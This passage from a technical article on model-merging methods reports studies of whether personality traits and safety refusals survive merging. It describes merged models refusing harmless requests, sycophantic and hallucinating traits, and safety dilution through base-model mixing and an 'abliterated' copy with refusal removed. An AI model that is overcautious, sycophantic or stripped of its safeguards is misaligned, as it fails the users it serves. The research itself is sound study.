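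3. **Average what agrees.** For each weight, average only the remaining changes that have the elected sign. Weight 1 takes copy A's change alone, weight 2 takes copy B's, and weight 3 takes the average of A's and C's.

The developer then multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the starting weights.

Training lowered weight 1 in two of the three copies, but the merged model has copy A's full increase because the vote depends on the total size of the changes, not the number of copies. A copy trained for longer or with a higher learning rate will often have larger changes and could outvote the others for that reason alone. That might be acceptable when every copy has learned a useful skill. But if two copies have learned opposite ways to share out food parcels, the size of their weight changes is not a good reason to prefer one over the other.

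TIES did better than earlier methods in most of the original tests, all of which measured skills. On seven language tasks with T5-Large, a text model from Google, averaging scored 59.6%, adding task vectors 73.3% and TIES 76.9%, while the separate specialists scored 88.8% on average. In a smaller T5 model, fixing $\lambda$ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score by 2.5 points, more than the 1.4 points lost by leaving out the sign vote.

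Better signs would improve merging considerably. In a test with eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those of a model trained on all the tasks together. This raised the merged model's score from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. But getting the signs this way requires the joint training that merging is supposed to replace.

### DARE: drop at random and rescale

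*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which modifies each task vector before merging. It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining changes by $1-p$. With $p = 0.5$, copy A's changes of $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$ might become $(1.8, 0, 0.8)$ or $(0, 0.2, 0)$.

Individual weights can end up far from their trained values, but each network unit adds up contributions from many weights. Let $x_j$ be the inputs to a unit and $\Delta w_j$ the changes to its weights, so that training changes its total by $\sum_j \Delta w_j x_j$. After DARE, the expected change is

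$$\sum_j \left[(1-p)\cdot\frac{\Delta w_j}{1-p} + p\cdot 0\right]x_j = \sum_j \Delta w_j x_j,$$

the same as before. The random error around this value has variance $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j(\Delta w_j x_j)^2$. It is therefore small compared with the total if many small changes push the unit in the same direction, but it can be large if the total depends on a few big ones.

Using their method, DARE, Yu and colleagues could usually delete 90% of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning with little loss of skill, and up to 99% in the largest models. Most of these changes were smaller than 0.002. DARE no longer worked after continued pretraining, which moved weights by around 0.03. Yu and colleagues also merged specialist models with 13 billion weights each. An instruction-following model merged with a mathematics model scored about 3% higher on school mathematics problems than the mathematics model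 alone.

With $p = 0.9$, two copies both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time, so their changes rarely conflict at a single weight. Random deletion of this kind helped merged models follow their intended personality traits. However, because rescaling preserves each copy's expected effect on a unit, DARE cannot resolve a conflict between those effects. If copy A's changes raise a unit's total by 1 and copy B's lower it by 1, the two effects still cancel on average after random deletion.

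### Spherical interpolation

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, moves between two vectors along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\text{slerp}(a, b; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between them. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the halfway point takes about 0.71 of each, while the average takes 0.5. This keeps the result as long as the originals. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so the angle between two copies' full sets of weights is very small. Applied to those full weights, SLERP gives nearly the same result as averaging.

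### When each vector affects only its own inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, proposed a general condition for task arithmetic to work, which they call weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and assume that these sets do not overlap. A network is disentangled if, for every input $x$ in $D_t$,

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k\tau_k\Big) = f(x;\,\theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t),$$

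and if inputs outside all of the sets get the same output as before training. In other words, adding the traffic-sign vector changes what the model does with traffic signs and nothing else. To measure how far a real network departs from this, the team counted how often adding a second vector changed the model's predictions on the first vector's task.

An earlier hypothesis was that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning makes such small changes that the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its linear approximation around the starting point,

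$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The same task vectors worked noticeably better in one network than in the other, which contradicts the hypothesis. The team then trained new copies inside the linear approximation from the start. The results below are for the smallest of three CLIP models, after adding the vectors for eight image tasks.

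| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share of the specialists' accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48.4 | – |
| Ordinary training and network | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary training, linear network | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Linear training and network | 76.5 | 85.4 |

Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1% in the linear networks, which shows that ordinary task arithmetic relies on nonlinear effects. But the linear networks kept a larger share of their specialists' accuracy, and the disentanglement measurements confirmed that their task vectors interfered less. Training inside the linear approximation combined high accuracy with low interference. Its advantage was smaller in the largest model, where this method kept 93.5% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 88.8% for ordinary training.

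Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Copies trained from random weights averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors to the random starting point produced a model that scored 5.5%, about chance.

If a network is linear in its weights, the changes made by different copies don't interact, but this doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Copy B's change still adds $\tau_B \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ to the output for every input, including copy A's inputs. The merged model keeps A's behaviour only if this term is close to zero on A's inputs.

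The assumption of separate inputs also limits how far the theory applies to dispositions. If copy A learned to share food parcels equally and copy B learned to serve clinic patients in order of arrival, a disentangled network could keep both habits. But if both copies learned about food parcels, their inputs overlap and the assumption fails. A tendency such as honesty is relevant to almost every input, so it has no separate set of inputs.

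### How reliable are these methods on current language models?

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight copies of each of several language models. Each copy had been trained on one task from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The table shows the average percentage of the copies' accuracy that each merging method lost.

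| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.0 | 19.1 |
| SLERP | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| TIES | 31.7 | 18.6 |
| DARE | 66.1 | 31.9 |

The first two rows are almost identical, probably because Cao and colleagues divide the sum of the task vectors by the number of copies, which makes it an average. Apart from DARE's poor results, the choice of method mattered much less than the choice of tasks. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, averaging lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.5% on SST-2, a test of telling positive reviews from negative ones, but from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

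Guessing on WNLI would give about 50%, so the merged model had not just forgotten the skill. It may have stopped giving valid answers or given the opposite ones. In the usual GLUE files, the label 1 means "follows" in WNLI but "does not follow" in RTE, a very similar task on which the merged model still scored 88.1%. If training used those labels, RTE's convention may have replaced WNLI's. One copy would then have dominated another that had learned to use the labels the opposite way.

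Cao and colleagues also tested how well various measurements predicted these failures. Conflicts between weight changes, including opposite signs and low cosine similarity, had almost no correlation with the failures. Differences in how the specialists represented inputs internally were a better predictor. Geometry partly explains why. If two specialists represent an input at points a distance $\Delta$ apart, any compromise must be at least $\Delta/2$ away from one of them. For many specialists in $d$ dimensions, with points at most $\Delta$ apart, the squared distance from the best compromise to the farthest point can be as large as $\Delta^2\frac{d}{2(d+1)}$.

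In August 2026, Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether interactions between copies cause these collapses. For a given prompt, Zhu recorded the internal state $h$ of the starting model, of the model with only copy A's changes, of the model with only copy B's, and of the merged model. The interaction, or cross-term, is

$$I = h^{AB} - h^{A} - h^{B} + h^{0}.$$

In the earlier example of two multiplied weights, the interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$ for an input of 1. If the interaction caused the collapse, removing it from the merged model's internal state while the model ran should have restored performance. Zhu tried this in models of two sizes, with two ways of producing a collapse, and removing the interaction repaired none of the damage.

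Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the copies' own changes, which move the model too far even without any interaction. A common measure of interference in the model's output was therefore little use for choosing a merging method. In the collapsed models, it differed by less than 2% between methods with very different performance. Measures based on internal states ranked the methods correctly, including on mathematics and coding tests with a 7-billion-weight model. The output measure also depended heavily on the prompt's format. Putting the same prompts in a standard instruction template hid much of the interference in two-task merges, even though it increased the interaction inside the network.

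Both studies used copies that the researchers had trained for known tasks or taken from a curated collection. Hitit and colleagues instead downloaded twelve publicly available copies of each of four recent Llama and Qwen models. They merged random subsets and measured general ability on 16 benchmarks. On average, single copies scored 1.11 points lower than their starting model. With task arithmetic, merges of two copies beat the starting model about half the time, and merges of six or more always did. Merging all twelve copies raised scores by an average of 1.02 points with task arithmetic and 0.13 with TIES, but lowered them by 2.36 and 5.36 points with two more elaborate methods.

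Their version of task arithmetic also averaged the task vectors, because the software divided the sum by the number of copies. The copies' task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% as long as each one ($1/\sqrt{12}$). The merged model therefore stayed close to the starting point, and varying $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.9 made almost no difference. When the researchers turned off the division, accuracy fell rapidly as $\lambda$ increased.

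They suspect that TIES did worse because trimming and sign voting prevent this cancellation. When the copies have no common purpose, the large changes left after trimming may be mostly noise, and TIES adds them at nearly full strength. Copies with clear roles were easier to combine. For two Qwen models, a merge of three mathematics copies and three medical copies did about as well in each field as a merge of only the three copies from that field.

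These benchmarks measured general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the copies' dispositions survived. One of the twelve Llama 3.2 copies had been trained for safety and another "abliterated", meaning that its developers had removed its tendency to refuse requests. The average of all twelve gained 0.89 points, but none of the 16 benchmarks tested whether it still refused harmful requests.

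## Do personality traits and safety habits survive a merge?

Dispositions can survive a merge, though often in a weaker form. A merged model can also lose a disposition while its general abilities stay almost intact. The clearest evidence comes from studies that train each copy towards a known disposition and then test the merged model for it.

### Turning one trait up and down

*Personality Vector* uses psychology's "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers made ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, and trained each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one trait. A personality vector is the task vector of one such copy.

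The researchers measured the traits by asking each model the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire as interview questions, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Training moved every trait in the intended direction. For extraversion, the original model scored 2.80, the copy trained to be high in the trait scored 4.48, and the copy trained to be low scored 1.95.

The researchers then added one personality vector at a time to the original model, at scales from 0.1 to 2. The correlation between the scale and the trait's score was above 0.9. With the two agreeableness vectors, the agreeableness score ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Scales above 1 exaggerated a trait beyond anything the trained copy showed. With the low-agreeableness vector at a scale of 1, the model wrote that it only cared about people who could help it reach its goals. At a scale of 2, it called the reader a pawn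 to use and throw away. The model's ability to follow instructions stayed stable throughout.

Traits also survived merging with copies trained for other purposes. The researchers trained a copy to play characters, including Beethoven, and merged it with the high-extraversion copy. Beethoven's extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9. The same extraversion vector, learned from English dialogues, raised the score of a Korean version of the model from 3.15 to 4.44. These merges scaled the personality vector by 1.4 and the other copy's changes by only 0.6, which favoured the trait.

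*Fusian* (2026) describes a way to control a trait's strength more finely in a model with 14 billion weights. The method saves sets of add-on weights at successive stages of personality training, then trains a small network that mixes them to reach a requested intensity. It too relies on a questionnaire, the Myers-Briggs test, to score the result.

### Combining five traits

Next, *Personality Vector* merged five vectors at once, one for each trait. Setting each trait high or low gives 32 combinations. Instruction-following suffered when the five scales added up to more than 2, so the paper kept each scale between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the average correlation between the intended and measured strength of a trait. For the second measure, each model described itself in 300 words, and text-analysis software checked these descriptions for language associated with each trait.

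| Method | Questionnaire | Language use |
|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 0.575 | 0.180 |
| Adding task vectors, with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 |
| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 |

DARE, which randomly deletes part of each task vector and scales up the rest, helped on both measures. But even with DARE, the intended personality was only faintly visible in the models' writing.

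The researchers blame overlap between the vectors. The ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3, even though half came from training towards the opposite end of a trait. All ten copies had learned to chat in a more personal, emotional way, so each vector contains this general change as well as its own trait.

This matters more with five vectors, as a simple model shows. Let each vector be $\phi_i = c + t_i$, where $c$ is the common conversational change and $t_i$ is the trait. Suppose every vector has length 1, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the trait parts are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. Then $\|c\|^2 = 0.3$ and $\|t_i\|^2 = 0.7$. In the sum of the five vectors, $5c + \sum_i t_i$, the common part has squared length $25 \times 0.3 = 7.5$ and the traits together have $5 \times 0.7 = 3.5$, so the common part grows from 30% of the squared length in each vector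 to 68% in the sum.

The fall in correlation from above 0.9 to 0.58 probably exaggerates the damage. The single-trait test used scales up to 2, while the five-trait test stopped at 0.4. With a narrower range of scales, random variation makes up a larger share of the differences in scores, which lowers the correlation even if each vector works as well as before. The improvement from DARE is better evidence of interference, because it comes from comparing five-trait merges with each other.

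Some pairs of traits may be impossible to combine fully. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a related technique that adds trait directions to a model's internal state instead of its weights. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that a model can express two traits at once if their directions are perpendicular or partly aligned, but that if they partly oppose each other, at least one trait stays weak no matter how much of the second direction is added.

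### Subtracting a trait does not produce its opposite

If high and low extraversion were exact opposites, subtracting the low-extraversion vector would make the model more extraverted. *Personality Vector* tested this by subtracting each vector from the original model at full scale.

| Trait | Original model | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
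| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

The researchers write that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score, but the score fell for every trait in their figures. Subtracting the low-trait vector still always left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait one, so the vectors contain some information about the direction of a trait.

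The common part $c$ can explain both patterns. If the high vector is $c + t$ and the low vector is $c - t$, subtracting them changes the model by $-c - t$ and $-c + t$, so both remove $c$. If the effects on the score add up, the average of the last two columns is the effect of removing $c$, and half the difference between them is the effect of $t$. For openness, removing $c$ lowers the score by 1.38 points, while $t$ shifts it by 0.58 in either direction. The common part has the larger effect for all five traits, although the two are close for extraversion (0.75 and 0.70).

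After subtraction, the models often gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". A judge would probably score such an answer low on almost any trait, so a low neuroticism score here may not mean the model had become calmer.

Training copies for both ends of a trait makes it possible to separate the trait from the common part. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four sets of add-on weights for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Two were for a warm or impersonal voice and two for concise or thorough answers. To combine warm and concise, they start at the midpoint of each opposed pair, add a multiple $\lambda$ of the difference between its two ends, and average the results:

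$$\Delta = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{\Delta_{\text{warm}} + \Delta_{\text{imp}}}{2} + \lambda_1(\Delta_{\text{warm}} - \Delta_{\text{imp}}) + \tfrac{\Delta_{\text{conc}} + \Delta_{\text{thor}}}{2} + \lambda_2(\Delta_{\text{conc}} - \Delta_{\text{thor}})\Big]$$

If each pair has the form $c \pm t$ with the same $c$, this simplifies to $c + \lambda_1 t_1 + \lambda_2 t_2$. With both multiples set to 1, the merged model gets each trait at full strength and the common change only once. Scaling a plain sum by a single number cannot achieve this. The method beat both summing and averaging on the validation requests, but Shen and colleagues also chose the multiples using validation data, so part of the advantage may come from that tuning.

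An AI judge then compared the merged models with their parents on requests that asked for both styles, counting ties as half a win.

| Merged model | Win rate against its voice parent (%) | Win rate against its length parent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89 | 72 |
| Warm and thorough | 81 | 47 |
| Impersonal and concise | 51 | 53 |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66 | 63 |

Two of the four combinations were clearly better than either parent. But every request asked for the styles being tested, so the test doesn't show whether a merged model would be warm or concise unprompted.

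### Refusing attacks and grading harm

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether two safety habits that serve the same purpose can be combined, using two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. They trained one copy on about 9,000 medical prompts to grade how harmful each prompt was on a four-level scale, which is mainly a skill. They trained the other in a disposition, refusing "jailbreaks" (harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), on about 262,000 examples.

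They merged the two copies in four ways, each with equal weights. The refusing copy had seen about 29 times as much data as the other, so they retrained it on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Correct grades | Attacks refused | Correct grades, equal data | Attacks refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
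| Grading copy | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusing copy | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

In the first set of merges, refusal dominated, and the merged models kept much of the refusing copy's excess caution. They answered 72.9% to 81.0% of harmless requests, compared with 92.9% for the original model.

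Choudhary and colleagues say that refusal overwrote the recognition of harm, but the grading scores may not show that. Guessing among four grades should be right about a quarter of the time, so a model that scores 0.6% is probably not giving usable grades. It may still register internally how harmful a prompt is and refuse instead of grading it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that information about harm was still readable inside models that had become less likely to refuse, not more.

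The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.011, so they did not oppose each other overall. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, with lengths from 0.84 to 1.41 against 0.20 to 0.35. Averaging halves both, but half of the refusal vector is still longer than the whole grading vector. TIES, which gives each change the sign with the larger total, kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the conflicts.

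The equal-data experiment supports this explanation only in part. Retraining on less data left far fewer large changes in the refusal vector, and refusal then survived less well under every method. With DARE and TIES together, the outcome reversed, as refusal fell back almost to its level in the original model and grading did better than in any other merge.

The two copies were now equally good at their own tasks, at 77.0% each, but plain averaging still kept only 13% of the improvement in grading, compared with 62% of the improvement in refusal. Something other than the amount of data must therefore favour refusal. Refusal may be easier to preserve because the original model already refused sometimes and a refusal needs only a short stock phrase, while a correct grade requires choosing among four answers.

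The experiment also has a confound, which Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. Less training made the refusal vector smaller and also made the copy worse at refusing (77.0% instead of 88.0%), so either change could explain why refusal survived the merge less well. They propose rescaling the original vectors to the same length before merging, which would change their sizes without retraining either copy.

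They also looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) that each model needed for its task. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading copy needed, but none could grade reliably. Finding that a merged model still uses the right components is therefore not enough to show that a behaviour has survived.

### Diluting safety training with a base model

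Developers can also average a chat model with its base model, the version from before it learned to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In that case, only one parent has the safety habits.

Developers have a practical reason to merge a base model with its instruction-tuned version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) shows that instruction training makes models badly overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. A half-and-half mixture of the two had a gap of 0.27 and answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, more than either parent.

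To check the effect on safety, they varied the mix of the two parents in steps of 10%, from all one parent to all the other, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic statements, and higher scores mean safer behavior. IFEval measures how well models follow exact instructions, such as a minimum length.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | ToxiGen, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | IFEval, Gemma |
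|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 | 77.1 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 | 76.2 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 | 47.5 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 19.4 |

Giving the base model 10% of the weight in the mixture removed about two thirds of Gemma's advantage over its base model on ToxiGen, and all of Qwen's. It removed less than 2% of Gemma's advantage in following instructions, so a developer who checked only that skill would have seen almost no change. The half-and-half Gemma mixture did well on MMLU-Pro but scored no better than the base model on ToxiGen.

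It is less clear which habit disappeared. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of toxic writing, but the usual version in their testing software has the model judge whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score was exactly 43.2 for the base model and the first three mixtures, which could mean that these models gave the same answer to every question. The sharp drop may therefore show that the models became worse at judging toxic statements, without showing that they wrote more of them.

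The researchers also argue that a mixture is always at least as safe as its base model, so mixing creates no new risk when the base model is already public. Their results do not quite support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen, eight of them between 57.8 and 58.6 and the ninth at 59.3. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, scores stayed nearly flat but were mostly a point or two higher than the base model's.

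Weight transplants give further evidence that refusal does not fade in proportion to the weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested prompts that the safe model refused and the other answered, so copying every weight would restore all the refusals. In one Llama pair, copying only the attention weights restored none of 30 refusals on SGXSTest, and copying only the MLP weights, which process each token separately, restored four. Most of the refusals therefore depended on both kinds of weight, or on the few weights that neither transplant included.

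Zong and colleagues added safety-trained MLP layers one block at a time, always choosing the block that helped most, yet some additions reduced refusals in five of six sequences. In a second pair of models, copying all the MLP weights restored most refusals but also brought over needless refusals on 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

### Behavioural vectors without training

Task vectors require training a copy of the model for each disposition. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute a similar weight change without training.

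1. They prompt the model with instructions to show a trait and with instructions to avoid it. An AI judge removes incoherent answers and those that do not show the intended behaviour.
2. They average the model's internal states over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $\bar{s}$ that represents the trait.
3. They turn this direction into a change to a weight matrix $W$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into separate input and output directions, gives $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. If $\mu$ is the average input to that matrix, the change is

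$$\Delta W = \bar{s}\,q^\top, \qquad q = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i.$$

For an input $x$, the change adds $(q^\top x)\,\bar{s}$ to the output. For the average input, the multiplier $q^\top x$ is $\sum_i \sigma_i|\mu^\top v_i|$, which cannot be negative, so adding the change pushes the model towards the trait and subtracting it pushes the model away. Changes for different traits add up exactly if they use the same $\mu$, but in practice each trait has its own, so they add up only approximately. The subtraction in step 2 also removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common, as Shen and colleagues' use of opposed pairs does.

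Perin and colleagues tested three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. They instructed models to show a trait, subtracted the vectors for all three traits at once, and had an AI judge score the instructed trait from 0 to 100. They also measured the effect on mathematical skill using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K (%) |
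|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
| Trained task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 32.9 |
| Training-free vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unedited | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 78.5 |
| Trained task vectors | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 74.0 |
| Training-free vectors | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 69.6 |

In Llama, combining the trained task vectors severely damaged mathematical ability. Subtracting the hallucination vector alone had lowered the hallucination score to 26.0, but combining the vectors reversed some of that improvement. The training-free vectors avoided both problems, but the coherence of answers to the sycophancy prompts fell from 90.2 with only the sycophancy edit to 61.1 with all three edits. In Qwen, the trained vectors preserved mathematical ability better than the training-free ones.

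The traits were not independent. Subtracting only the hallucination vector from Llama reduced its evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and its sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. Subtracting only the evil vector barely changed its hallucination score, which was still 93.8. A developer who wants to change one trait could therefore change others without noticing, and cannot assume that two traits affect each other equally.

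A model can still lose skills when an edit is computed from copies trained in opposite directions. Perin and colleagues also tested contrastive weight steering, which computes the edit from one copy trained to show a trait and another trained to avoid it. In Llama, it reduced hallucination to 3.3, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.3%.

Similar edits might repair copies before a merge. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the starting model's refusal direction into the weights of a copy that refuses less often after specialised training.

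### How far do these results generalise?

The Gemma and Qwen mixtures are enough to show that a safety measure can collapse while the skill of following instructions barely changes. But general claims such as "refusal survives better than judgement" or "opposite traits share most of their weight changes" need evidence from many models and many pairs of dispositions.

The same merge can have opposite effects on two models of similar size. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five copies each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on different mixtures of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness data. They measured honesty with a test of how often models make things up. Averaging the Llama copies raised the score from 53.5 to 57.8, higher than any of the five copies. Averaging the Mistral copies lowered it from 62.2 to 60.6, although the copy trained only for honesty had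 reached 65.2.

A combined score can also hide which habit changed. Yang and colleagues report that their merging method improved Llama's harmlessness by 34.7%. This figure averages two tests. The score for safe behaviour fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9, while the score for avoiding needless refusals rose from 27.0 to 69.3, so the whole gain came from the model becoming less overcautious. Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) merged pairs of copies trained to give explanations that reflect how they reached their answers, and the merged models did better on most measures of this but worse on one that uses paraphrased text.

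Questionnaire results are especially weak evidence for general claims. In the five-trait merges, adding task vectors gave a correlation of 0.58 on the questionnaire but only 0.18 on language use. Neither measure shows what a model would do when its choices have consequences, so the agreeableness results give little reason to expect a merged model to share food parcels more generously.

As in Zhu's tests, the wording around a prompt can also affect the result. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) found that using the training format for prompts hid a twenty-fold difference in interference that was visible in another format. A disposition that appears to survive when tested in its training format may not survive in ordinary use.

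The models in these studies have between 1 and 27 billion weights, far fewer than the specialists that large developers combine. Hu and colleagues found that in larger models, accuracy changed more smoothly along the line between the base and instruction-tuned versions, and mixtures gained more. But the drop on ToxiGen occurred in their 12-billion-weight Gemma model, so smooth changes in skill don't guarantee smooth changes in safety. They ran the safety tests on only one size from each family, so their results don't show whether the drop shrinks with scale.

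Testing many pairs would be more informative than studying one more pair in depth. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) tests how skills and conventions survive merging in 39 pairs of specialists. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had simply trained for longer on different tasks, and some had shared training data without any conflict. Before each merge, the researchers asked both parents the same questions and counted how often they confidently disagreed. They then compared this count with the accuracy lost in the merge. The same procedure could work for dispositions if researchers replaced accuracy with a measure of how much of each parent's behaviour remained.

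## What happens when copies were trained toward different preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For chat models, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

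Suppose copy 1 learns to maximise a reward $R_1$ and copy 2 learns to maximise $R_2$. If a developer averages the two copies, does the resulting model maximise a compromise between the rewards? The simplest compromise is a weighted reward, $\mu_1 R_1 + \mu_2 R_2$, in which the shares $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ add up to 1. The developer could judge the averaged model by comparing it with a single model trained on the weighted reward.

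### When the average is the best compromise

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, work out the answer for rewards shaped like an upside-down bowl. Assume that copy $i$ has reached the weights $\theta_i$ that maximise its reward, and that the reward falls with the square of the distance from there:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \tfrac{h_i}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_i\|^2$$

The number $h_i$ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the reward falls. Most smooth functions look like this close to a maximum, so the assumption is reasonable if the copies stay near each other. At the maximum of the weighted reward the gradient is zero, so

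$$\sum_i \mu_i h_i(\theta_i - \theta) = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i h_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i h_i}.$$

If every reward has the same curvature, the $h_i$ cancel and the best weights are $\sum_i \mu_i\theta_i$. A developer who wants a 70/30 compromise can then average the copies 70/30 and get exactly the model that training on the 70/30 reward would have produced.

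Under this assumption, at the midpoint between two copies' weights, each reward also falls by only a quarter of what it would lose at the other copy's weights, because half the distance means a quarter of the squared distance.

### When the rewards have different curvatures

If the curvatures differ, the best compromise lies closer to the copy whose reward falls more steeply. Suppose a model has a single weight, copy 1's optimum is at 0 with a curvature of 9, copy 2's is at 1 with a curvature of 1, and the two rewards have equal shares. The formula gives a best compromise of $(9 \times 0 + 1 \times 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.1$. The table shows how far each reward falls below its maximum.

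| Weight | Loss of $R_1$ | Loss of $R_2$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copy 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 (best compromise) | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 (copy 2) | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

The plain average is much worse than the best compromise, and also worse than copy 1 on its own. Yet there is no barrier between the copies, because each reward is higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two copies. A test for loss barriers would not detect the problem.

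With one weight, the developer could fix this by averaging the copies 90/10. With many weights, the ratio of the copies' curvatures may vary from weight to weight, and then no single proportion suits them all. For example, suppose there is a second weight with the two curvatures swapped, so that copy 1 is at $(0, 0)$ and copy 2 is at $(1, 1)$. The best compromise is $(0.1, 0.9)$, which is not on the line between the copies. Its average loss is 0.45, compared with 1.25 at the midpoint, which is the best point on the line.

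Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of shortfall, assuming that each weight affects the rewards independently. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two curvatures at any weight, and suppose that each reward would lose $\Delta$ if the other copy replaced its own. For equal shares, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2.$$

The two-weight example reaches this limit, with $M = 9$, $\Delta = 5$ and a shortfall of 0.8. If the curvatures never differ by more than a factor of two, the best average falls short by less than 3% of $\Delta$. As the ratio between the curvatures grows, the limit approaches 25% of $\Delta$.

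### Fisher-weighted merging

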